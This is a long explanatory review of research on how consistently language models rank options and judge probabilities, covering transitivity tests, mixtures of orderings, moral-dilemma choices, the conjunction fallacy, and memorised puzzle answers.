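The researchers interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference when a prompt forces a choice. On pairs where GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a rate of 50%, and this improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back. But averaging would also help if the models had slight preferences and a position bias strong enough to hide them, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were indifferent.

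### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested the single-ordering assumption directly in September 2026, using seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. In two tasks, which had factual answers, the models compared the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the third, they chose the funnier of two jokes. In the fourth, they chose which of two people to sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people had decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

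The four wordings came from two phrasings of the question, each used with and without a role, such as professional comedian. For the city task, the researchers left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of the previous one on the list, so that a small error in the census estimates could not change which answer was correct.

Their test measures how far each triple falls short of the strong condition. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. Some shortfalls will appear by chance even if the model has one ordering, so the researchers estimated how large they should be:

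1. They ranked the items by average win rate.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two items' averages. The curve could take any shape in which a larger gap never lowers the predicted rate.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data.
4. They compared the average shortfall in the real data with the simulated ones.

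The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

When the researchers repeated the test within each wording and order, the median excess on city populations ranged from 6.3 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B to 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B. With so many comparisons, even 0.02 points was statistically significant. The method also uses gaps in average win rate in place of gaps in score, which Chawla and colleagues justify only for scores that are close together. Very small excesses are therefore weak evidence against a single ordering.

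The repeated tests show that differences between wordings can't fully explain the cycles, but they don't remove position bias, which can create cycles when the presentation order is fixed. The test on pooled data handles a constant position bias better because the two presentation orders offset each other, but it mixes four wordings that might each have their own ordering of the claims. Fixing the wording and averaging over the two presentation orders would address both problems.

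Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, and they name *Utility Engineering* as the most direct example of the assumption they reject. Their test supports a weaker conclusion, because it assumes that noise affects every item equally, whereas *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. The earlier example, in which C has a variance of 15.5, would fail their test even though it has only one ordering.

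### How many orderings?

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each reply, the mixture selects ordering k with probability π(k). It then flips a fair coin with probability α(k), to represent cases where a model picks at random, and otherwise chooses according to the items' scores θ in that ordering:

P(i beats j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k))))]

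where the sum runs over the orderings. The effective number of orderings depends on how evenly the replies are spread among them. It is 1 if a single ordering accounts for every reply, 2 for an even split between two, and about 1.4 for a split of 90% to 10%. These are the estimates:

| Model | Cities | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
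| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 4.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 2.81* |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 2.43 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. Estimates near 5 also need caution because 5 was the maximum. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

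The number of orderings depends on the task as well as the model. Gemma 4 31B's judgments required one ordering for cities, isotopes and moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. A single ordering is not a sign of knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little idea of the isotopes' half-lives may settle on one uninformative ranking, while partial knowledge leads to several.

In the city task, the orderings disagreed mainly about particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 41st in its most common ordering, but third and nearly level with New York in two others, which together accounted for 41% of replies. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. For DeepSeek-R1, 13.8% of triples that included Denver broke the strong condition, compared with 5.7% of all triples. The paper's appendix gives the overall figure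 as 42% without explaining the difference, so the contrast between Denver and other cities is more informative than either total.

Ambiguous city boundaries are one possible cause, since a city's population, like Mérida's area in the earlier case, depends on where one draws the boundary. But no sensible boundary gives Denver nearly as many people as New York, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

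Another possibility is that there is a single ordering in which Denver's score is unusually noisy. The two explanations predict different win rates. If Denver is third in some replies and 41st in the rest, it should beat the 10th city about as often as it beats the 35th. Its win rate should instead rise steadily against smaller cities if its score varies along a bell curve. Chawla and colleagues did not fit a single ordering with unequal noise, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

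Answers that mix several orderings can be reasonable when the questions are about quantities. Someone unsure of Denver's population could give some probability to its being very large and some to its being modest. If they answered each question at random, in proportion to these probabilities, their answers would follow a mixture of orderings and satisfy the triangle inequality. DeepSeek-R1's answers might reflect this kind of uncertainty, although a 41% chance that Denver is the third-largest city would be far too high.

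The question "Which claim is more likely?" asks directly about probabilities. A model with one settled set of probabilities would always choose the same claim from a given pair, unless it considered them equally likely. If a model's answers came from several orderings, its confidence in the claims would be changing from reply to reply.

### How strong is the evidence for a mixture?

A mixture with five sets of scores can fit almost any data better than a single set can, so Chawla and colleagues tested it on pairs it had not seen. They removed every comparison for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing win rates. They repeated this until they had predicted every pair. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

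The gains were small or absent on city populations and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to models having close to one ordering on those tasks, but they estimate two or more orderings for four of the seven models on cities. For those four, the fitted orderings describe the data without clearly improving predictions. The half-life results are better evidence that a model can have several orderings of the same facts.

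The effective number of orderings also tracks a model's inconsistency poorly. On half-lives, the median excess shortfall was 7.7 points for OLMo 3 7B and 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, yet the number of orderings was one for OLMo and about four for DeepSeek-R1. Position bias may account for part of OLMo's excess, because the shortfalls come from prompts with a fixed order and the orderings come from pooled data, but the effective number of orderings is still not a good measure of cycles.

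The fit uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so the data can't show whether two replies came from the same ordering. If every pair splits evenly, the model may be choosing at random, or it may be following a ranking half the time and the reverse of that ranking the other half. The fit separates the orderings by assuming that each follows a Bradley-Terry model. It also pools all the prompts, so some of the "orderings" could be effects of wording or position.

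Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the orderings, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. An easier check would be to ask a model many times to rank the same few items, with the full ranking in one reply each time. If the model switches between a few orderings, the rankings should fall into a few groups.

They also name correlated noise as a rival explanation. Suppose a model's impressions of A and B rise and fall together, perhaps because both are cities in the same state, while its impression of C varies separately. A could then beat B nearly every time while both beat C only 60% of the time. This breaks the strong condition as the 60/40 mixture does, even though each item has a single average score. Correlated noise can't produce majority cycles if it follows a bell curve. Majority cycles would therefore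 be better evidence for distinct orderings than failures of the strong condition are.

The clearest case of a mixture is in human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, which split into three orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, gave priority to doctors, executives and people obeying the law. The third, with 15%, fitted neither description. Several orderings are to be expected when many people contribute answers. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models might acquire several orderings in a similar way, from the text of millions of authors and the feedback of many annotators. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but do not claim to have found such a mechanism.

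Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the most common human ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The overall rankings of Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 12B were almost uncorrelated (0.06), although both models come from Google.

### Moral choices under three models of consistency

Wasson and colleagues, in November 2026, compared the explanations without fitting any scores. They checked each of the 60 sets of choices, 12 per model and each covering seven moral violations, against three standards. The weak utility model requires one ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model requires it to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. The general random utility model allows any mixture of rankings. (The name is confusing, because Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for a single ordering with equal noise.)

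To test for a mixture, they listed all 5,040 rankings of the seven violations and had a computer search for weights that reproduced the 21 choice probabilities. The triangle inequality alone would not have been enough, because mixtures of more than five items must meet further conditions. These are the numbers of sets, out of 12, that met each standard:

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
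|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The mixture fitted only 13 of the 60 sets, while a single ranking fitted 36 at the 50% standard. This need not contradict Chawla and colleagues, because the mixture standard is very demanding when a model's choices are close to certain. If a model chooses A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 98% of the time to fit a mixture. A rate of 90% would fail, although the ranking would still be clear. Some of GPT-5.2's sets met the 90% standard and still failed as mixtures. The results record only whether a set passed, so they don't show how many failures were this slight.

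Averaging makes the mixture standard easier to meet. Combining two mixtures of rankings always gives another mixture, so sets that all pass will still pass when averaged, and sets that fail may pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all 12 sets but passed once the researchers averaged them. Averaging can also create a single ranking, but unlike with mixtures, it can destroy one too. For example, A might beat B, B beat C and A beat C at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues pooled eight combinations of wording and order before fitting their mixtures, which may be one reason mixtures did better in their study.

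Averaging also changes how the models compare with people. In an earlier study of human moral judgment that Wasson and colleagues adapted, most people ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did the same when their choices were averaged. But human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more serious than the examples of disloyalty in every set, so the models may simply have picked the more serious example. One set included a woman throwing her cat across a room and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

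Wasson and colleagues also report that people's moral choices have proved transitive under suitable models of choice, while many of the language models' choices did not. The test is stricter for language models, however. Researchers estimate a person's choice rates from a limited number of answers, so they excuse violations small enough to be chance. A language model's token probabilities are exact, so even a small violation counts.

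### The same dispute about people

In his 1969 experiment, Tversky showed people every pair of his five gambles 20 times, with other choices in between, and treated the gamble a person chose more often in each pair as the preferred one. Some people's preferences formed the predicted cycles, and he concluded that these people had no consistent ordering. Hundreds of later papers cite the result.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that majority cycles can come from a mixture of consistent orderings, as in the voting example. They used the triangle inequality to reanalyse Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found violations no more often than the roughly 5% their statistical test would produce by chance. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper, recommends abandoning the use of weak stochastic transitivity to test whether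 an individual's preferences are transitive. *Risky decision making* agrees that a mixture could have produced Tversky's results, and reports that recent attempts to replicate them did not find the same pattern.

In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor take a view closer to Tversky's. They fitted a model based on his ideas to six replications and found that many individuals broke the weak condition in the way the model predicted. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as evidence, because a mixture of orderings can also break the weak condition.

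In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to 20 open language models, writing the odds and prizes in six formats. Averaged over both orders, the models' choices formed cycles in 330 of 6,000 triples. Of these, 222 ran in the direction Tversky's theory predicts and 108 in the other, which suggests that some cycles came from a rule like the one he described. One model, Qwen 3 30B, accounted for 54 of the 222. Song and colleagues report far more violations than studies of people found with the same gambles.

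Their results also show how easily a model's choices can fit a mixture. At a temperature of 0.2, the choices fitted one in 25.2 of 30 conditions on average, and at a temperature of 2 they did so in 28.1. Higher temperatures move every choice rate towards 50%, and rates that are all 50% always fit a mixture. The adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. If a language model chose at those rates at temperature 1, doubling the temperature would change them to 75%, 75% and 60%. The sum of the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A would drop from 2.1 to 1.9 and satisfy the triangle inequality, although the model had not changed. The weak condition is safer in this respect, because temperature never changes which option is ahead in a given prompt.

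Song and colleagues also showed 12 of the models their ten most recent choices before each new question. The number of conditions that fitted a single ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7, although such a reminder might have helped a model with several orderings stick to one. The models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of their earlier answers.

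Even a perfect fit to a mixture of orderings does not prove that a model has consistent orderings. If it followed the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A in half its replies, and the opposite cycle in the other half, it would choose each claim in a pair 50% of the time. Those rates fit a mixture, although none of the replies came from a ranking. Asking for all three comparisons in the same reply could reveal the cycles, which separate questions about each pair can't do.

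## Do models rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts?

A ranking can be free of cycles and still be impossible as a ranking by probability. Suppose a model orders three claims about a woman named Linda like this, from most to least likely:

1. Linda is active in the feminist movement.
2. Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.
3. Linda is a bank teller.

This ranking is transitive, and it could stay the same however the claims are ordered or paraphrased. But it rates "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the ranking breaks the conjunction rule and no assignment of probabilities is consistent with it. Tests of transitivity miss this error because they only compare a model's verdicts with one another, and checking the conjunction rule also requires knowing what the claims mean.

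A researcher can test the conjunction rule with only one comparison and knows the right answer in advance. A model that guessed at random would be wrong 50% of the time, and so would a model that always picked the first option, if the researcher listed the conjunction first in half of the prompts.

Early language models usually rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. Recent general models seldom do this when they estimate a probability for each claim, but in October 2026 a commercial decision model chose the conjunction in more than half of its answers.

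### The Linda problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then choose which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second.

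The usual explanation is representativeness, which means judging how likely a claim is by how well it matches a description or a typical case. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist makes the claim match her better but also makes it less probable.

The size of this mistake depends on the added detail. Let f be the probability that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller. The conjunction is f times as probable as "bank teller" alone. If f is 0.95, the two claims are almost equally likely and choosing the wrong one does little harm, but if f is 0.1, the conjunction is only a tenth as likely. Error rates therefore depend on which details the researcher adds, much as flip rates depend on how closely matched the pairs are.

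### Misreading the question

People who choose the conjunction may have understood the options differently from the experimenter. Next to the longer option, "Linda is a bank teller" can sound like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, the conjunction is the right choice whenever Linda is more likely than not to be a feminist, given that she is a bank teller. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes a broader version of this objection, that people take "and" or "probability" in a sense the experimenter didn't intend.

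The evidence suggests that misreading is at most part of the explanation. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues described in the review, offering money lowered the error rate from 58% to 33%. Money doesn't change what the options mean, so some of the errors were probably careless, although it may also have led people to reread the options. In another experiment in the review, neither money nor feedback helped unless the problem was simpler. People also break the rule when they estimate a probability for each claim, a task that makes the contrast between the options less prominent than choosing between them does.

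*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) defends a third explanation, random error. Suppose someone's estimates of the two probabilities each vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If "bank teller" is 2 points more likely than the conjunction, the conjunction will still get the higher estimate 44% of the time. If the difference is 20 points, this will happen 8% of the time.

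All three explanations predict more errors when f is high. A likely detail makes the conjunction a better match for the description, favours it on the "not a feminist" reading, and brings the two probabilities closer together. *Surprisingly Rational* reports that people do make more errors as the conditional probability of one part given the other rises, but this pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations. An error rate well above 50% is more informative, because independent random errors of the same size can't put two claims in the wrong order more than half the time.

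The objection about misreading may well apply to language models, since they learn from text in which people use such contrasts. If a model read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", its confidence in the two claims could be coherent, but it would not be judging the claims the researcher wrote. Changing the option to "Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" would remove the ambiguity.

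### Early errors

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" as the more likely description, an error people also make. But its answer was approximately correct on a problem about a taxi accident, in which people often ignore how common each colour of taxi is.

GPT-3's training data may have included the Linda problem, so *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested the model's successor, GPT-3.5, on a new version. The prompt described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in the corner of a café. GPT-3.5 had to choose whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. It chose the conjunction 18 times out of 20, compared with 10 out of 20 for people.

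All ten people who chose "an artist" explained that the conjunction had to be less likely. GPT-3.5 chose "an artist" once, and its only explanation was that a woman who is reading may not like to read. On the remaining try, it replied that it lacked the information to decide. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose, but nothing in these replies suggests that GPT-3.5 was applying the rule that a conjunction is less likely.

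In this example, someone reading in a café very probably likes to read, so f is close to 1 and the two claims are almost equally likely. A slight preference for the longer or second option could therefore be enough to decide the answer. The 18 choices show that GPT-3.5 did not apply the rule, but they don't show that it judged the conjunction to be much more likely than its part.

In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) gave the same question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (through Microsoft's Copilot), Google's Gemini and Llama 2 70B, and then replaced the suggestive words with codes. "Artist" became "b321", and "likes to read" became "4l5i". The models then made fewer errors, so the meaning of the words must have contributed to the errors. But the codes also hid the evidence that the woman likes to read. Hiding that evidence lowers f, so all three explanations predict fewer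 errors.

### Did models recognise the puzzle?

By 2024, models such as GPT-4 often answered the original Linda problem correctly. They might have learned that a conjunction cannot be more likely than one of its parts, or only that "bank teller" is the answer when a question mentions Linda. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which by writing hundreds of new conjunction problems and changing details that should not affect the answer.

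Their test uses matched pairs. A model answers two versions of each problem, and the researchers count the pairs on which it is wrong only on the first version and those on which it is wrong only on the second. If the change makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. They discard pairs on which the model is right both times or wrong both times, because such pairs don't favour either version. With counts a and b, the test statistic is

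z = (a − b) / √(a + b),

and values above about 1.6 would be unlikely by chance.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed the added detail from one that fitted the story to an irrelevant one. One story describes a hungry woman, Michelle, who finds her refrigerator empty. The options are that she will buy food at the grocery store, and that she will buy food there because she found nothing to eat at home. The second version gives an unrelated reason instead. Each cell shows how many of 400 pairs a model got wrong only with the fitting detail, followed by how many it got wrong only with the irrelevant one:

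| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 360 / 5 | 321 / 10 | 241 / 17 |
| No examples, step by step | 281 / 3 | 296 / 12 | 229 / 10 |
| One example | 33 / 0 | 32 / 22 | 136 / 15 |
| One example, step by step | 101 / 8 | 58 / 22 | 157 / 13 |
| Three examples | 1 / 0 | 26 / 18 | 140 / 9 |
| Three examples, step by step | 72 / 3 | 44 / 19 | 129 / 14 |

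For GPT-4o without examples, z is 355 / √365, or 18.6. Across nine models and six kinds of prompt, 51 of the 54 differences were statistically significant. Random error can't explain the top row, because GPT-4o chose the conjunction in at least 360 (90%) of the 400 problems with a fitting detail.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial patterns instead of reasoning. The size of the error rate supports this conclusion, but the effect of the detail is weaker evidence for it, because fitting details raise f. For example, if Michelle buys food, the empty refrigerator is almost certainly the reason. Three quarters of the problems joined the two parts with "because", "to" or "so that". In these problems, a model may also take "more likely" to mean "the better continuation of the story".

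Three worked examples nearly eliminated GPT-4o's errors. Telling it to think step by step helped without examples but hurt with them. GPT-4o could evidently apply the conjunction rule, or something equivalent to it, once examples had shown what the question was about. Claude 3 Opus improved much less.

The second experiment changed the worked example and left the questions alone. One prompt contained the original Linda problem with its solution, and the other a similar problem about a man named Bob. These are the numbers of problems, out of 500, that each model got right after only one of the examples:

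| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the name Linda, but the two examples differ in other ways. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and the question about him is which option is "more possible". His problem also lists the conjunction first, so the right answer comes second, whereas in the Linda problem it comes first. The right answer also came first in at least 400 of the 500 test questions. A model that copied the position of the answer from the example would therefore do well after Linda and badly after Bob, even if the names had no effect.

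This would also explain part of the gain from examples in the first experiment. GPT-4o seems to be an exception. Replacing Linda with Bob hardly affected its direct answers, so its improvement probably came from the rule. For Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B, swapping the options in the Bob problem would show how much of the drop came from position.

A third experiment replaced celebrities with unknown people. One question asked whether it was more likely that the first show of a future Taylor Swift tour would flop, or that it would flop but she would eventually sell over a million tickets. The paper states that celebrity names misled every model, but only 19 of its 54 tests were statistically significant. 13 of those 19 came from the 18 tests without worked examples. Here too, changing the name affects f, because the name Taylor Swift is good evidence for high ticket sales.

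Jiang and colleagues reported that hints also improved accuracy. The weaker hint only identified the question as a "Linda Problem" about the conjunction fallacy. The stronger hint explained the rule and instructed the model to choose the option with a single event, so the model could answer correctly just by following instructions.

### Always right, then always wrong

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between a familiar problem and a new one. The researchers tested JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the original problem and an adapted one. In both, JEV chose between a claim about a person's occupation and the same claim with membership of an activist group added. The researchers collected 250 responses for each order of the options.

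JEV was right in all 500 responses to the original problem and wrong in all 500 to the adapted one. These are the average probabilities it gave the right answer:

| Problem | Right answer first | Right answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| Adapted | 2.9% | 2.2% |

The average preference for the right answer was about 2.3 in log-odds on the original problem, but the adapted problem produced a preference of about 3.7 for the wrong answer. The bias towards the first option was only about 0.4 in the original problem and 0.1 in the adapted one, so neither position bias nor random error can explain the reversal. JEV's confidence score, which runs from 0% for an even split to 100%, averaged about 95% on the adapted problem.

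Five hundred responses to one prompt establish JEV's answer to that prompt almost beyond doubt, but they test the rule on only one question, and the comparison between the original and the adaptation rests on two. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more questions, varying the topic, the plausibility of the added event, the wording, the quality of the grammar, and the language. JEV chose the conjunction in 54% of the 15,000 responses they collected.

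Overall, JEV was slightly less accurate than chance, but its answers were not random. Across both orders, it was wrong in every response on nine of the 30 tasks, right in every response on eleven, and mixed on the other ten. Its accuracy was 52.3% when the single claim came first and 39.8% when the conjunction did. This 12.5-point difference came entirely from the ten mixed tasks, where accuracy averaged 37.5 points higher with the single claim first. On two of them, reversing the options changed accuracy from 0% to 100%.

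The paper gives no breakdown by topic, plausibility or language, so it shows that formulation matters but not which features matter. Given Jiang and colleagues' results, plausibility is the obvious candidate. If the added event was likely in all nine failures and unlikely in all eleven successes, JEV would be choosing whichever claim better fits the description, and its answers would not be evidence of confidence in either claim.

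Memorisation might explain why JEV got the original right, but Imperatrice and colleagues don't treat this as established. It can't fully explain JEV's performance, because JEV was also right every time on eleven of the new tasks. JEV was also right in all 1,500 responses to three adapted puzzles of another kind, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. One was a cycling version of the question of what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second.

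### When the remembered answer is wrong

A memorised answer would have helped JEV with the adapted conjunction problem, because "choose the single claim" was still correct. To find out whether a model is reciting a memorised answer, a researcher has to change the puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered 97 well-known puzzles in mathematics and logic. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether they can all become the same colour. They can't, though proving it takes some work. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so they can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

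Every model did worse on the easy versions. The percentages of right answers were:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

GPT-4o reproduced the original solution almost exactly, with a wrong final answer, on 31 of the 97 easy versions. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so on 22. Counting only wrong answers can miss this reliance on the original solution. On the chameleon problem, o1 correctly answered yes, but its argument used the original proof and left out the simple pairing.

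To check that the models could solve the easy problems, the researchers rewrote 64 of them with new settings. The chameleons, for example, became supporters of three football clubs. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. o3 rose from 75% to 80%, or about three more puzzles. Familiar wording was a large problem for the older models and a smaller one for the newest model in the study.

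Models still sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts as of June 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were much better at standard probability exercises than at counterintuitive problems, where getting the right answer sometimes seemed to depend on recognising familiar phrasing. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally more robust.

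The same method would work on the Linda problem. A researcher could keep the description and ask whether "Linda is a bank teller and is not active in the feminist movement" is more likely than "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Neither claim is part of the other, and the second is probably more likely. A model that chose the first would probably be applying the answer to the original problem. A model that chose the second here and "bank teller" in the original would be correctly treating the two questions differently.

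### Recent general models

The best results come from experiments in which models gave numbers. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that many people had already completed. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, quotes violation rates from that study of 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people. GPT-5 sometimes rated a conjunction above one of its parts but never above both. People typically make the same kind of error in the Linda problem, where they rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", but few would rate it as more likely than "feminist".

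Jhang tested later models on new character sketches, such as a keen birdwatcher who might drive a truck for a living. When each claim had its own prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its higher reasoning setting) on average rated conjunctions below their less likely part. But an average can hide individual violations. If a model rated nine conjunctions 5 points below their less likely part and one 10 points above, the average would still be 3.5 points below.

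Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report rates for individual violations, again from numerical estimates. The second column is the share of conjunctions that a model rated above one of their parts, and the third is explained below:

| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
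| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The test has 50 items but probably fewer independent comparisons. The paper elsewhere refers to ten sets of claims, and all its conjunction rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons per model. If so, Mistral Large made two errors and Haiku 4.5 made one, and a model with no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. Across ten languages, Haiku's rate ranged from 5% to 15%, while Sonnet 4.6 made errors only in Japanese. Sonnet's results across languages make it more likely that its true rate is low, at least for these ten sets.

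These results do not contradict JEV's 54%, because the models and items differ and a model that estimates each probability separately doesn't have to choose between two descriptions of the same person. In *OptimismBench*, models also give a probability from 0 to 100 with a short reason, which makes it harder to interpret the question as being about fit or typicality. Because ratings are whole numbers, a model can also give a claim and a conjunction the same rating, which doesn't break the rule.

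The reversals in the last column come from a test of whether a model's probability estimates move in one direction as evidence builds up. Each scenario has four steps. In an invented example, a student studies for one, two, four or eight hours before an exam. The estimated chance of passing should rise at every step, so a fall counts as a reversal. The paper gives 96 items and 72 pairs, which fits 24 scenarios with three neighbouring pairs each.

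Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training has fixed simple errors like the conjunction fallacy but not errors in reasoning over several steps. That follows only if every step should move the probability in the expected direction. The conjunction rule is a matter of logic and holds for any claims, but more of a cause doesn't always make an effect more likely. More exercise improves fitness up to a point and then raises the risk of injury, and an applicant with 30 years of experience may be less likely to get a junior job than one with three. A model would be right to lower its estimate at such a step.

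The paper does not show the scenarios, so readers can't check whether this happened. There is some reason to suspect it did, because the five models come from three companies and differ in their conjunction errors, yet their reversal rates all lie between 27.8% and 33.3%. The models could share a weakness, or about a third of the steps in the scenarios could lack the expected effect. Random variation would add more reversals, because neighbouring steps may differ by only a few points and the models answered at temperatures of 0.7 or 1. Publishing the reversal rate for each step would help separate these explanations. If the models reversed at the same steps every time, those steps would be the first to check for a flaw in the test.

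## Do comparisons agree with the model's own numbers?

A model might give rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and a late train 50%, then pick the late train when asked which is more likely. The numbers and the comparison then rank the two claims in opposite orders. Researchers test for this by asking for each probability in a separate prompt, asking for the comparison in a third, and checking whether the model picks the claim with the higher probability. A mismatch doesn't show which ordering, if either, reflects the model's real confidence.

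Random error will produce some mismatches, as it does in tests of the conjunction rule. Suppose a model's estimates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and it compares two claims by making a new estimate for each. The comparison will contradict the stated numbers 14% of the time when one claim is really 10 points ahead, and 48% of the time when it is 2 points ahead.

A comparison really contradicts a model's own numbers only when it picks the item with the lower number. Wang and colleagues' *TrustJudge* counts it as an inconsistency when a judge gives two responses the same score and then prefers one of them, but scores are often too coarse to show a small preference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs had identical scores. When GPT-5 compared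 two responses directly, it nearly always chose one, although it could declare a tie. These choices identified the better response more reliably than the scores did, so the comparisons added information that the scores had lost.

### Ten quantities, two ways of asking

Lehmann and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, though the models ranked things such as rivers and cities by quantity, not claims by likelihood. The ten quantities were atomic number, building height, mountain height, city population, country population, chilli pepper heat, social media followers, river length, stadium capacity and university enrolment. The ten models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so even the largest were small compared with today's leading models.

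Each pair of items appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked which item was larger and three asked which was smaller, each in both orders. Other prompts asked for the figure for each item separately. From the replies, the researchers calculated three measures:

- pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons that were right
- numerical accuracy, the share of pairs that the model's own numbers put in the right order
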